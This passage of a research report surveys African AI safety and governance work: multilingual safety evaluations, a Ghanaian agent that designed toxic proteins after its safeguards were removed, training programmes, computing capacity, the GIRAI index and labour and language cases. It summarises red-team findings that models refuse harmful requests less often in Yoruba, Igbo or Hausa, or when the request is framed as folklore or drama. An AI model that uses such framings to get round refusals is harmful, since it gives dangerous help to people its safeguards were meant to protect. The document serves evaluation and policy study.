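The gap is small for the two closed models at the top and very large for the smallest open-weight ones. AfriqueQwen, which developers adapted for African languages, did better than the unadapted Qwen model. But it is also about twice as large, so adaptation may explain only part of the difference.

The judge and the top-scoring model both come from OpenAI, so the judge may have scored that model too highly. Vij and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a judge from a different model family. Azime and colleagues did have people check a sample of the judgments, and this kind of bias would not explain why Gemini's gap is also small.

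Azime and colleagues found that models often appeared safe only because their answers to harmful requests were too garbled or incomplete to help. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a similar result from tests of six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. In Yoruba, poor comprehension did more than safety rules to stop models engaging with prompts. This protection may disappear as models get better at African languages, so developers who improve a model's Yoruba should test its safety again.

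*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports a more alarming result, but it deserves less weight. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, but only 35 to 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. The study used just 14 prompts per language and identified refusals mainly by searching for English phrases, so it may have counted a refusal in Igala as help. The English prompts were also blunt, while the others presented the request as folklore, history or drama, so the difference could come from the storytelling as much as from the language.

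Most African languages have no AI safety tests. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) adds whole conversations in ten African languages, and the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts languages by how ready they are for safety benchmarks. Together, these projects cover only a small share of the continent's languages.

The results support Ireri and colleagues' claim that a language gap exists, but give weaker support for its link to severe risk. The gap is widest in small models, which fall outside the paper's definition because they are not frontier AI and are less likely to have dangerous abilities. It is much smaller in the more capable closed models. Small models can still give people bad medical or legal advice, so the gap matters a great deal for everyday harm.

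These scores do not show that frontier models are safe in every language. AfriGuard reports them for only two closed models, and its prompts do not represent the best efforts of a determined attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), industry guidance on weapons and hacking risks, acknowledges that safety training can weaken when users write in less common languages or mix several. If developers think this matters for severe risks, they should test for those risks in African languages and publish the results.

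### A test of dangerous capabilities in Ghana

One African team has directly tested an AI agent for an ability that could contribute to mass harm. *Can Large Language Models Design Biological Weapons?* (Hattoh, Ayensu and colleagues, 2025) reports the toxin experiment that co-author Darlington Akogo described at the 2025 webinar. The agent, Moremi Bio, produced designs for 1,020 proteins and 5,000 small molecules, and software rated all the proteins highly toxic.

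Hattoh and colleagues say this challenges the claim that language models cannot design biological weapons. The experiment is a good reason for concern, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. The toxicity ratings came from computation, and a toxic design is still far from a weapon that someone has made and used. Because the team had removed the safeguards, the experiment also does not show whether a member of the public could get the same help. To meet Ireri's standard of amplification, the team would need to compare what the agent can do with what a trained person could do using existing software.

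The case also helps to show which foreign test results apply in Africa. A model can design the same things wherever it is run, so African governments can probably rely on foreign tests of such abilities. Test results for safeguards are less transferable, because safeguards may fail in another language. Estimates of the damage are the least transferable, because an outbreak that one health system contains could overwhelm another.

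### Testing on a small budget

African evaluators can start with free tools. Ireri and colleagues recommend Inspect, software from Britain's AISI that lets researchers write a test once and run it on many models. Inspect does not include prompts in African languages or knowledge of local conditions, so researchers would still have to spend time and money on those.

The paper probably overstates the cost of using commercial models. It gives a minimum price of $10 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one) and says that a project needing 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month. At that price the tokens would cost $500, so $6,000 may be the yearly cost. Testing more models and languages still raises the bill quickly. Using 50 million tokens for each of three models in each of ten languages would cost $15,000, more than ILINA's stipend for a junior fellow. Running the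 largest open-weight models instead would require equipment that costs $40,000 to $300,000 even second-hand. Smaller ones need machines costing $4,500 to $9,000.

Ireri and colleagues suggest testing in tiers to save money. A small, cheap model handles most cases and passes only the difficult ones to an expensive model. If the small model settles nine cases out of ten, spending on the expensive one falls by about 90%. Researchers can also compress large models to run on cheaper machines, share equipment, or apply to companies for free computing time.

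The cheap model is the weak point because if it classifies a harmful answer in Hausa as safe, the expensive model will never check that answer. AfriGuard suggests that such errors would be common, because nearly half of the specialised safety filters scored 53.1% or less on a standard measure of accuracy when sorting African-language prompts into safe and unsafe. A small filter that Azime and colleagues trained on African data did much better for its size. Whichever filter they use, evaluators should ask native speakers to check a random sample of the answers it passed as safe. This would cost little and show roughly how many harmful answers the filter had missed.

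A small budget could also pay for research on conditions other than language. Orembo points to a scheme at Kenya's Communications Authority for supervising new AI applications, which could be a place to start. The clinics in the Gates and OpenAI plan may be an even better one. Researchers could give nurses invented cases in which the software sometimes recommends the wrong treatment, and count how many errors the nurses catch on a quiet day, on a busy day and after the connection fails. If they caught nearly all of them, the portability gap would look less dangerous, at least in those clinics. If they missed many, the health ministry would have a strong reason to delay the tool or change how nurses use it.

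## How do they train people and build technical capacity?

African AI governance organisations use "capacity" to mean four things: researchers who can design safety tests, officials who understand the results, computers to run the models, and institutions that will repeat the tests when the models change. Even an inexpensive test needs all four. The organisations have done the most to train researchers, but have published little about what those researchers do afterwards.

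The ILINA Program and AI Safety South Africa mainly train researchers. The African School on Internet Governance teaches officials, among others, and the Global Center on AI Governance teaches both researchers and officials. The University of Cape Town is planning a shared computing cluster, and its hub wants to make AI safety part of ordinary degrees, so that teaching could continue after any single grant ends.

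### Fellowships and degrees

ILINA's fellows begin with a seminar and then do their own research. The ILINA Program (2024) offered each fellow $3,500 and invited work on animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI. By 2025 the seminar was entirely about AI. Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* sets out nine weeks on AI governance and three on research methods. Participants start with how a computer works and by the ninth week discuss who should pay when an AI system does harm.

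Most of the syllabus's examples come from the United States and the European Union. That is reasonable, since many of the leading companies are American and the EU has passed the most detailed law, but a graduate who wants to advise a Kenyan ministry will have to learn Kenyan law elsewhere.

It is unclear how much ILINA now pays its fellows. *Junior Research Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, gives the stipend as $5,000 for 2026, with weekly seminars from April to June and at least 20 hours of research a week from August to November. AI wrote the listing, so the details may be slightly wrong. In its Manifund appeal, ILINA describes its $12,000 stipend as more competitive. Over four months of research, that would be $3,000 a month, compared with $1,250 for the $5,000 stipend. The lower stipend could exclude graduates who have to support a family.

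The Cooperative AI fellowship in Cape Town also paid $3,000 a month, plus housing and flights, according to UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025). The programme lasted three months, and the organisers accepted about one applicant in 100. One project tested whether AI agents can faithfully represent people's views in a debate, and another measured whether agents share private information at the right times.

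Stipends made up 46% of the $20,500 cost per fellow, housing 10% and research managers' salaries 9%. Most of the fellows' home countries were outside Africa, so the fellowship may have done more to raise Cape Town's profile than to train Africans. The Manifund appeal lists both as aims, and adds that Cape Town could suit researchers who have trouble getting visas elsewhere. It would be useful for a donor who mainly wants more African researchers to know how many places the next round will reserve for them.

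The Cape Town hub plans two honours courses, one interdisciplinary and one for mathematics students. It also plans red-teaming workshops and a quarterly hackathon, according to the UCT AI Initiative. Free online material would go to AI4D's partner laboratories across the continent. The UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* mentions training for more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries. It doesn't make clear whether this is a target or a result, but a target seems more likely because the organisation is so new.

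Research ICT Africa runs a smaller scheme for four researchers who have a doctorate or are working on one at a southern African university. They spend three months on its Just AI framework, so they probably learn more about law and inequality than about testing models.

### Teaching officials

At a roundtable in February 2026, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said many governments think AI simply means ChatGPT. Chinasa Okolo said suppliers were bombarding African governments with AI products, many of them unnecessary. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) summarises the discussion.

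The Global Center on AI Governance runs a one-week course on AI and human rights at the University of Pretoria and a five-week course on AI ethics and policy at the University of Cape Town. It also offers ten lectures on the economics of AI through the University of the Witwatersrand, a course it first ran with Google. The Center says its courses and training programmes have trained more than 150 researchers, policymakers and innovators, but does not say how many were officials.

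The African School on Internet Governance is better suited to people already in government. The 2026 school, held in Accra over five and a half days, included people from five French-speaking countries and Portuguese-speaking Mozambique, which most of the English-language programmes do not reach. Participants looked for gaps in the African Union's AI strategy and played ministers, company leaders and activists who had to agree on a policy. APC, one of the conveners, reports that they also developed recommendations for the strategy's review. That review is due in 2027, so the recommendations could be of some practical use if the AU reads them.

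In a week, an official could learn to ask a supplier for test results in the languages that citizens speak, and to delay the purchase if there are none. Learning to test a frontier model takes longer. The procurement training may be the most cost-effective in the field, because one official can affect a contract that covers a whole country.

### What students and staff report

*Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, by Aryee and colleagues, reports a survey of students and staff in five countries about AI education in general, not safety. The online survey, funded by a Microsoft institute, collected 156 responses over about two months. Most respondents thought AI would shape their field, but few had much practice. On a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always), students averaged 0.98 for taking part in AI activities such as workshops.

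About half the respondents said that fees and other costs kept them out of AI courses, and over a third blamed slow or expensive internet. Nearly half did not know what programmes existed. When the survey asked what would make AI education more effective, these were the most popular answers:

| Improvement | Respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Internships and closer links with companies | 76% |
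| Better computers and laboratories | 69% |
| Help with the cost, such as scholarships | 68% |
| Practical projects | 67% |
| Guidance from a mentor | 63% |
| Course materials that suit a wider range of students | 60% |

Among respondents who found their AI courses very relevant, only 28% agreed that they were prepared for jobs, while 41% were neutral and 22% disagreed. These results do not support the abstract's claim that most of this group felt well prepared.

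When asked whether their country had a national AI strategy, 69% of respondents were unsure, 17% said it had none and 14% said it had one. Yet about three-quarters of the responses came from Ghana and Rwanda, which both have a strategy. If students and university staff have not heard of these strategies, few other citizens are likely to hold their governments to them.

The sample is a poor guide to Africa as a whole. Ghana supplied 57.8% of the responses, while only about eight came from Kenya and about six from Zambia. Aryee and colleagues describe Zambia as having a distinct emphasis on computer vision, but six people are far too few to support that conclusion. Men made up 64% of the sample, and the largest age group was 18 to 24. People with no internet access could not answer at all, so the survey probably understates lack of access as a barrier.

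The findings still suggest a problem with how organisations choose whom to train. The Cape Town fellowship had far more applicants than places, so there is no shortage of interest in elite training. The students in the survey needed more basic help, such as an affordable course they knew about, a working computer and a first project. An elite fellowship does little for these students, although its graduates might later teach them.

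### Africa's share of computing power

Africa has 18% of the world's people, according to the World Economic Forum, but only 0.6% of its active data centre capacity, according to the Africa Data Centres Association's 2026 report, which ITWeb summarises. The report counts 360 megawatts in Africa. *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (Okonji, 2026) quotes a higher estimate of 500 to 600 megawatts from Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics.

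The percentages are also rough. An official of the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, put Africa's capacity at about 500 megawatts. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* (2026) calls this 1% of the global total, but the newspaper's own global figure of 122 gigawatts would make Africa's share about 0.4%.

These figures cover all data centres, including those that host ordinary websites and company records. The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap* (2026) reports Zibi's estimate that about 0.2% of the world's AI computing resources are in Africa. Per person, that is roughly one-ninetieth of the world average.

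The gap is unlikely to close soon. TechAfrica News (2026) cites a forecast that Africa's data centre capacity will triple to about 1.2 gigawatts by 2030, while the world's will quadruple. It describes Africa's share as broadly flat, but those growth rates would reduce it by a quarter.

Companies are adding AI equipment, mostly in South Africa. CIO Africa reports that the technology company Cassava received a first batch of about 3,000 graphics processing units (GPUs) there, the chips that train and run AI models. In August 2026, four other companies began installing more than 400 GPUs for what they called Africa's most powerful AI cloud, according to Tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026). That claim seems inconsistent with Cassava's much larger number, unless the newer chips are far faster or the companies were comparing only certain services.

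### What a safety researcher can do without it

The continental figures are a limited guide to an individual researcher's access to computing. Someone in Kampala can rent GPUs in Virginia, so the immediate obstacle is often money. The Cape Town fellowship budgeted only 2% of its costs for computing, about $410 per fellow, although the cloud company Lambda also donated GPU time.

A lot of useful work needs almost no computing power. Fellows at the ILINA Program can study topics such as how the law should protect whistleblowers at AI companies and who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. They can also study threats to poorer countries by reading the literature and interviewing experts. With a modest budget, they can send prompts to commercial models over the internet and assess the answers.

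*Now*, a Kenyan researcher's web page (ashioyajotham, 2026), describes an ILINA project that adjusts a model's internal activity to detect and correct deceptive behaviour as it happens. The researcher is testing whether the method also works in Swahili. This kind of research requires a model whose internals researchers can inspect, but a small open-weight model on one or two rented GPUs can be enough for a first experiment.

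Researchers without substantial computing power cannot train a large model several times to find out which part of the training made it unsafe, and they cannot easily check whether a method that works on a small model still works on a large one. They can write about such questions, but they have to rely on experiments by companies and richer universities. This may be one reason so much African work on AI safety consists of policy papers, though the legal training of people such as Abungu is another.

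More computers would not by themselves let African researchers study the internal workings of the most advanced companies' AI models. The companies do not publish them, so even a researcher with 1,000 GPUs would need permission. Thigo similarly said at the roundtable that African scientists needed access to models for evaluation.

### The Cape Town cluster

The University of Cape Town leads the African Compute Initiative, which AI4D funds. UCT AI Initiative's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026) announced a GPU cluster that should open by about March 2027. The university expects around 100 active users in the first year and aims for 300, at five or more institutions, by the end of the third year. Researchers with unreliable internet will be able to prepare their work offline and collect the results once they reconnect.

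The announced plan to turn African researchers from consumers into "creators of frontier AI" is too ambitious, because up to 300 people sharing a university cluster will not train a frontier model. They could adapt smaller models to African languages and test the models' safety properly. That would be valuable enough, especially as demand for the university's existing cluster already exceeds its capacity.

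The design was not yet final in May 2026, when the university held a workshop with researchers and funders. Participants stressed that a cluster is of little use without storage, technical support and training (Thwani, 2026, *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*). Rob Simmonds, who helps run another of the university's computing systems, warned that a cluster loses the most value in its first 18 months. A slow start would therefore waste much of the money.

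The university also has to decide who can use the cluster. Georgina Rakotonirainy, a statistician there, pointed out that equal shares of the machine, equal waiting times and equal access for each institution are all fair in some sense but can conflict. Safety researchers will compete with people who work on disease, weather and language technology, and may get very little time unless the university reserves some for safety tests.

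Some organisations rely on donated computing power instead. The Rockefeller Foundation (2025) arranged for several of its grantees in eight African countries to use Cassava's equipment. This is quicker than building a cluster, but access lasts only as long as Cassava chooses to provide it.

### Institutions that last

South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) has a cheaper approach. It sets up parts of retired supercomputers at universities and other sites and trains local staff to run them. In its first decade the project installed 35 small systems in 11 countries and trained more than 700 people, according to CSIR's *Retired supercomputers power Africa's problem-solver pipeline*. The old machines are no use for large AI models, but the training is a more lasting benefit because the staff could run better equipment if someone paid for it.

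The Deep Learning Indaba (2026), an annual gathering of African machine learning researchers, reports that its local groups were active in 47 countries in 2025. Few AI safety organisations in Africa have close to that reach. They could probably find more students by offering a day on safety at the local groups' events than by starting a new group in each country.

### Does the training work?

Most organisations report how many people they taught, but the Cape Town fellowship's appeal on Manifund also includes some career outcomes. Its profile of Leo Hyams, the founder of AI Safety South Africa, says that Hyams helped at least ten people with major decisions to move into AI safety. One became a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Ten is a respectable number for one person, but some of these people might have entered the field anyway.

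Condor Camp, held in South Africa in November 2024, produced better evidence. It introduced 24 people to AI safety and surveyed them before and after. The number who saw a lack of knowledge as an obstacle to working in the field fell from 15 to eight, while the number who saw funding as an obstacle rose from five to ten. The participants apparently learned about the field, including how few people in it get paid.

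According to the organisers' report on Manifund, a third of the participants later applied for entry-level positions. All of them passed the first screening, but only about two got further. Six participants helped start safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. These results are encouraging for one camp, although the report doesn't compare participants with similar students who did not attend.

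The Cape Town fellowship's organisers could easily make that comparison by asking the ten fellows and the 20 or 30 applicants they nearly chose what they are doing two years after the programme. If both groups have similar jobs, the fellowship was mostly good at picking talented people. It is too early to judge the first fellows, who finished only in April 2026.

A second fellowship can be a step towards a job, but it can also mean that there was no job to go to, so it is an uncertain measure of a training programme's success. Christopher Clay looked up more than 600 participants and alumni of nine AI safety fellowships, none of them run from Africa, and found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. ILINA's 2024 announcement lists other fellowships among its alumni's achievements, including one at GovAI, a British research organisation.

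### Do the trained people leave?

ILINA and Hyams give examples of where the people they helped went but do not report how many stayed in Africa, so it is unclear whether the training mainly supplies staff to African organisations or foreign ones.

The case against emigration is strong in such a small field. When a researcher leaves Nairobi for London, there is one fewer person to teach the next group or answer a ministry's questions at short notice. A new employer also influences what a researcher studies. Someone who might have tested a Kenyan welfare system could spend their career on American regulation, which many others already study.

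But people abroad can get mentors, money and computing power that they could not get at home, and some share these resources. Hellina Hailu Nigatu, an Ethiopian researcher at Trinity College Dublin, studies gender bias in machine translation for three Ethiopian languages. According to the Deep Learning Indaba, seven Ethiopian women students worked on the project as paid researchers and received computing power and mentoring. Abungu has studied at Harvard and Cambridge and still coordinates ILINA.

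Others have stayed. Devon Jarvis started learning machine learning as a volunteer at the Indaba in 2017, earned a doctorate in Johannesburg, and then set up one of Africa's first computational neuroscience laboratories. Jarvis and Nigatu were both recognised in the Indaba's 2026 awards, so they are not typical. People who emigrated and lost touch, or who stayed but left research, would not appear among the award winners.

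Whether emigration does harm depends largely on what the person would have done at home. Kenya loses a researcher if one of its universities had a post for them. If they would otherwise have taken an unrelated job at a bank, the field in Kenya loses little and may gain a useful contact abroad. The worry about funding at Condor Camp suggests that the second case is common, though one camp is too little evidence to be sure.

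Donors who want people to stay should therefore pay for jobs as well as training. Ten places on the Cape Town fellowship cost about $205,000. At the fellowship's rate of $3,000 a month, the same money would pay five researchers for a year and leave about $25,000 for computing and other costs.

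## How do they study and influence AI's social impact?

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) is the main African-led study of how countries manage AI's effects on people. The Global Center on AI Governance published the first edition in 2024 and the second in July 2026. The index defines responsible AI as AI that respects human rights at every stage, from design to everyday use. It compares what governments and civil society do about AI. It does not count the people AI has helped or harmed, so other groups have to investigate those effects case by case. A few of these groups have changed what companies and officials do.

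### How the 2026 index works

The second edition covers 135 countries, 39 of them in Africa. The launch text in African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026) describes the method, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The Center took international commitments on AI, including UNESCO's and the OECD's, and turned them into indicators that a researcher can check. One is whether a government must disclose the algorithms it uses.
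2. Civil society groups that work on digital rights reviewed the framework.
3. The Center hired a local expert in each country to collect evidence from November 2023 to September 2025.
4. The evidence fell under three pillars: AI policy, civil society engagement, and enabling conditions. The policy pillar covers both the rules and whether anyone has carried them out.
5. The Center grouped the indicators into five areas: public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety. Each country got a score out of 100 for each area and an overall score.

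Nigeria's overall score of 45.93 is the average of its five area scores, so the areas apparently count equally. A country that is secretive about the software in its welfare offices can therefore make up for it by scoring well on skills training.

The main improvement on the first edition is a clearer distinction between having a policy and carrying it out. Researchers looked for institutions, budgets, monitoring systems and other evidence of activity. They found such evidence in only 55% of cases where a framework was in force, and in 45% of those in the Global South. This is a fairly low bar, since an oversight office with staff and a budget would presumably count even if it had never stopped a harmful system.

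The method also favours governments that publish what they do, because researchers can only record available evidence. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024) acknowledged this problem in the first edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*, along with the risk of cultural and political bias. They also said the index did not measure how well AI systems met responsible AI standards, or what large technology companies did in each country. Leaving out the companies is a serious omission for Africa, where most of the advanced systems come from abroad.

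The amount of evidence is unclear. The launch text gives more than 68,000 data points, but the Global Center on AI Governance had earlier reported over 100,000. The larger figure may include material that reviewers later removed.

### Africa's results

Africa averaged 21.79 out of 100 on a global index, the lowest of any region and below the world average of about 35, according to Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026). Six African countries scored above the world average: Nigeria (45.93), Egypt (41.26), Kenya (39.53), Ghana (38.43), Benin (37.01) and Morocco.

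News reports disagree about which African country came second in the 2026 Global Responsible AI Index. 360 Mozambique's *Nigeria Tops Africa in 2026 Global Responsible AI Index* ranks South Africa second, with 29.68 points and 77th place in the world, but the index's own regional ranking has Egypt second. South Africa can have come no higher than seventh in Africa, because six African countries scored above the world average and 29.68 is below it. The countries 360 Mozambique names next (Libya, Zambia, Gambia and Mauritius) all scored slightly lower than South Africa, so it may have used a list that started with South Africa.

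Researchers checked 39 African countries and found no framework for about four-fifths of the indicators. They found 170 cases where a framework did cover an indicator, but only 21% of those were legally enforceable. The rest were mostly strategies, guidance and drafts. The Global South as a whole shares this weakness, with 78% of its frameworks non-binding.

African governments had acted on 65.52% of their frameworks on labour and skills, but only 20.45% of those on ethics and sustainability. This may be partly because a training course is easier to start than a system for monitoring data centres' water use. The percentages are probably based on small numbers. If the first represents 19 out of 29, for instance, a couple of countries could shift it noticeably.

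The figure Segun and colleagues cite, 11 of 41 African countries active on AI safety, comes from the 2024 edition. Africa was behind even a low worldwide figure, as only 36% of all countries had any government activity on the subject. Le360 lists five African countries with new AI safety measures in the 2026 edition: Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria. Some of these may already have been among the 11, so the two figures shouldn't be added together. Côte d'Ivoire's inclusion is surprising because Iluobe and Selvan rated its national strategy low on safety, but the two studies may have looked at different documents.

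Nigeria scored highest on trust and safety (63.45) and lowest on the use of AI in public services (23.65). Public services were also the weakest area worldwide, and only 18% of countries require governments to disclose the algorithms they use. A lack of disclosure can undermine other protections. Nigerian law, for example, prohibits decisions about people based solely on automated processing, but a woman whose benefit claim is rejected can hardly use that rule if nobody tells her that software made the decision.

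AI can also be used harmfully in countries that score well. The Center found documented cases of what it calls "unacceptable-risk AI" in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda, and Kenya and Ghana have two of the continent's top four scores.

GIRAI leaves out 15 African countries. Lawyers Hub, the Nairobi policy group, has tried to cover all 54 in its own index. According to its *Bridging the Gap*, 97 of its policy fellows did the research. A second index is useful even where the two overlap, because large disagreements about a country would show where the evidence is thin.

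### Did Nigeria really improve so much?

Nigeria scored 7.21 in 2024 and 45.93 in 2026. The Nigerian research organisation Dataphyte reported the earlier score, along with the African average and the Netherlands' result at the top of the table. South Africa, which led the continent in 2024, has had a very different two years:

| | 2024 score | 2024 world rank | 2026 score | 2026 world rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
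| Nigeria | 7.21 | 80th | 45.93 | 38th |
| South Africa | about 27 | 42nd | 29.68 | 77th |
| African average | 5.8 | | 21.79 | |
| Netherlands | 86.16 | 1st | 69.58 | 5th |

Some of Nigeria's rise probably comes from a change in the scoring method, since top scores fell while bottom ones rose. The Netherlands lost almost 17 points, and Dutch AI governance is unlikely to have got that much worse in two years. Meanwhile, the African average nearly quadrupled.

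For the first edition, researchers in each country answered 1,862 questions, 98 on each of 19 topics, about government frameworks, government actions and the work of groups outside government. Adams and colleagues then adjusted the scores using World Bank and Freedom House data on matters such as corruption, the rule of law and freedom of expression, which lowered the scores of countries with weak institutions. With an adjustment of 0.5, for example, a country with evidence worth 14 points would have received seven. In 2026 "enabling conditions" became a separate pillar. If that pillar replaced the old adjustment, countries with weak institutions could have gained many points without doing anything new.

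The new structure may also explain South Africa's fall. *South Africa Tops Africa On Responsible AI Use Index* (Afadhali, 2024) reports that in 2024 the country scored 68.53 for the work of non-state groups but 3.26 for government frameworks. Any method that gives more weight to government policy would count against South Africa, which still has no national AI strategy.

A new scale cannot so easily explain why Nigeria overtook every other African country. Nigeria ranked tenth on the continent in 2024, with a score about 1.2 times the African average, and by 2026 its score was 2.1 times the average. In between, it adopted a national AI strategy, which Iluobe and Selvan also rated highly on safety, and issued a data protection directive with extra safeguards for children. *Nigeria Ranks First In Africa On Latest Global AI Index* (Odoh, 2026) reports that Nigeria's technology ministry also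 points to an index of government readiness to use AI, in which the consultancy Oxford Insights moved the country from 103rd to 72nd. This is only mild support for a real improvement, because readiness to use AI differs from protecting people against it.

Nigeria's Data Protection Act, one of the achievements the Center praises, predates the rise. It became law in June 2023, five months before the first edition's cut-off date, so researchers could have counted it in that edition. It may just have fit the 2026 indicators better.

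Nigeria probably improved more than most African countries, but its gain of almost 39 points is not a reliable measure of how much it improved. The Center could measure this by applying the 2026 method to the 2024 evidence, at least for topics that appear in both editions. In a simpler comparison, it has already found that the average country in the Global South had frameworks on 2.5 of the index's topics in the first edition and 4.7 in the second. That increase is better evidence of progress than any of the scores, even if most of the new frameworks are non-binding.

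### What people do with the scores

Nigeria's government publicised the country's first place within days. Odoh's account of the ministry's statement covers the rise of 42 places, the praise for AI literacy and the minister's plans for a $1 trillion economy, but does not mention the score for public services. TechCabal's *Nigeria becomes Africa’s highest-ranked country for Responsible AI* suggests the result will make the country more attractive to investors.

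In *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*, the Nigerian free-expression group Media Rights Agenda uses the same index to argue for further reform. It welcomes the protections for children's data but calls for three things that are missing: a comprehensive AI law, independent oversight, and openness about automated decisions by officials and companies. These demands are sensible, and campaigners can cite the public services score when they raise them with a minister who has just celebrated the ranking.

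Rankings can also distort policy. A government that wants to climb quickly could publish guidelines on each topic, which is cheaper than hiring inspectors. The Center has made this harder by scoring implementation, but a ministry could still announce a committee that never meets. I expect the index to do the most good where local groups check whether such committees meet.

### Much of the work happens outside government

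African civil society groups and universities are often more active on responsible AI than their governments. Using 2024 data, the Global Center on AI Governance found non-state groups working on responsible AI in 30 of 41 African countries. The most active countries were South Africa, Tunisia, Benin and Morocco. Only six African governments had any initiative on gender equality.

Universities do much of the work on AI's social impact. Adams and colleagues list 13 African countries with university activity on responsible AI, including Senegal and Mozambique. In Kenya, CIPIT studied gender bias in AI assistants and warned that imported products could introduce such biases. Outside the universities, the Polaris Association in Senegal consulted young people about the national AI strategy, and AfroLeadership in Cameroon works on who controls data and who benefits from it.

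African groups also pay more attention than groups elsewhere to languages and culture, and to public awareness and participation. Both priorities make sense on a continent where citizens may be unable to read a consultation document or use a chatbot in their own language.

"Non-state" includes private companies as well as civil society. A country counts as active if researchers find any relevant initiative, which could be a long research programme or perhaps a single workshop. Nigeria's 2024 scores give a better idea of the difference in effort. Non-state groups scored 21.05, which is still low, compared with 6.97 for government actions and 3.9 for government frameworks.

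The Center concludes that local research centres need more long-term money, and that global reports on Africa should rely less on research from richer countries. It is a local research centre, so it has an interest in the first point, but a centre on one-year grants will struggle to study how AI changes informal work over a decade.

The 2026 edition reports that African civil society groups mostly raise awareness, train people and build partnerships, and that fewer of them try to hold anyone to account. Training is easier to fund than accountability work and less likely to antagonise government. Also, only 36 of the 135 countries have a working mechanism for civil society to take part in AI governance. The groups that have brought about the most change have often gone to court or built something themselves.

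### Work: the Kenyan content moderators

AI systems and social media platforms depend on people who label data and remove harmful posts. Governments have done much more to train workers for AI than to protect them from its effects. In the 2026 index, 72 countries had frameworks on retraining, but only 39 had any on labour protection.

In the best-known African case, Daniel Motaung sued Facebook's owner, Meta, and its contractor Sama in Kenya in May 2022 over pay, working conditions, poor psychological support and the suppression of a union. Motaung, a South African, had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi and lost his job in 2019 after trying to organise his colleagues. Sama also labelled data, and in January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that its Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which used the labels to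 build a safety filter for ChatGPT.

Sama stopped moderating content in early 2023 and dismissed about 260 moderators. More than 180 moderators then brought a second case, claiming that the dismissals were unlawful and that a new contractor had refused to hire them. On 1 May 2023, over 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union.

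Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it, because it was a foreign company and had not employed the moderators directly. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024 and allowed both cases to proceed, without deciding whether Meta had done anything wrong. The ruling matters beyond Facebook because AI companies also buy labour through contractors, and workers who can sue the customer have a defendant with the money to pay.

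The moderators got a union and the right to be heard in court, but many of them lost their jobs in the process. Workers and their lawyers won the ruling with help from the British legal group Foxglove, and a policy paper would probably not have achieved it. The work also moved to Ghana, where British journalists in 2025 found moderators describing similar distress while working for another of Meta's contractors. A victory in one country can push such work into another, which is a good argument for common labour standards across African states.

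### Elections: a place to report fakes

Only 49 of the 135 countries in the 2026 index have frameworks that address misinformation and violence involving AI. CIPESA has tried to fill this gap before an election by asking Kenya to treat AI for voter targeting as high-risk. The Africa Public Interest AI Council launched in October 2026, too recently for anyone to judge its effect on a vote.

Before South Africa's 2019 election, the non-profit Media Monitoring Africa worked with the Electoral Commission to set up Real411, a website where anyone can report suspected disinformation, hate speech or incitement. Reviewers assess each complaint and can ask a platform to act or refer the matter to the authorities. The scheme does not depend on software that detects AI, which is sensible because a false claim about polling hours does the same damage whether a person or an AI wrote it.

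In July 2023 the commission and Media Monitoring Africa signed a cooperation agreement with Google, Meta and TikTok ahead of the 2024 election. X, formerly Twitter, did not join. In March 2024 an altered video spread on X in which Donald Trump appeared to endorse a new South African party, uMkhonto weSizwe. A voluntary agreement covers only the companies that sign it, so people can still spread fakes on other companies' platforms.

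The scheme gave voters somewhere to complain and gave officials a contact at three large companies. It is unknown whether the scheme changed what voters believed, and finding out would be hard. A useful first step would be to publish, for each election, how long platforms took to answer complaints and how often they agreed with the reviewers.

### Languages: building the missing data

Masakhane (roughly "we build together" in isiZulu) is a network of researchers who work on African languages. When it began in 2019, most African languages had few texts for training translation systems and no agreed way to measure the systems' quality. Masakhane invited volunteers to help, including translators and native speakers with no training in machine learning. In 2020 the network published translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages.

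Members then worked on software that finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text, which search engines and news archives need. They annotated news articles in ten African languages, and later in 20. The larger dataset gave them the test data they needed to evaluate the common shortcut of training a system on English and then applying it to a language with little data. Starting from a better-chosen language, often a related African one, raised accuracy by an average of 14 percentage points.

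Researchers can now train and compare AI systems in languages where they previously had almost nothing to work with, but it is less clear how many farmers or patients have noticed a difference. Governments have started to help, and 52 countries in the 2026 index run language or cultural projects related to AI. Few require developers to use diverse data or adapt their products to local languages, so companies can still sell systems that work badly in languages such as Igbo.

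Large companies can also use open datasets built by volunteers for free, a problem Pria Chetty calls openwashing. Lawyers at the University of Pretoria and CIPIT have helped to develop one answer, the Nwulite Obodo licence. Its terms are generous to users in developing countries, while richer users are expected to give something back to the communities that supplied the data. The licence will be hard to enforce because it is difficult to prove that a company trained a model on a particular dataset.

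### Which AI tools actually help?

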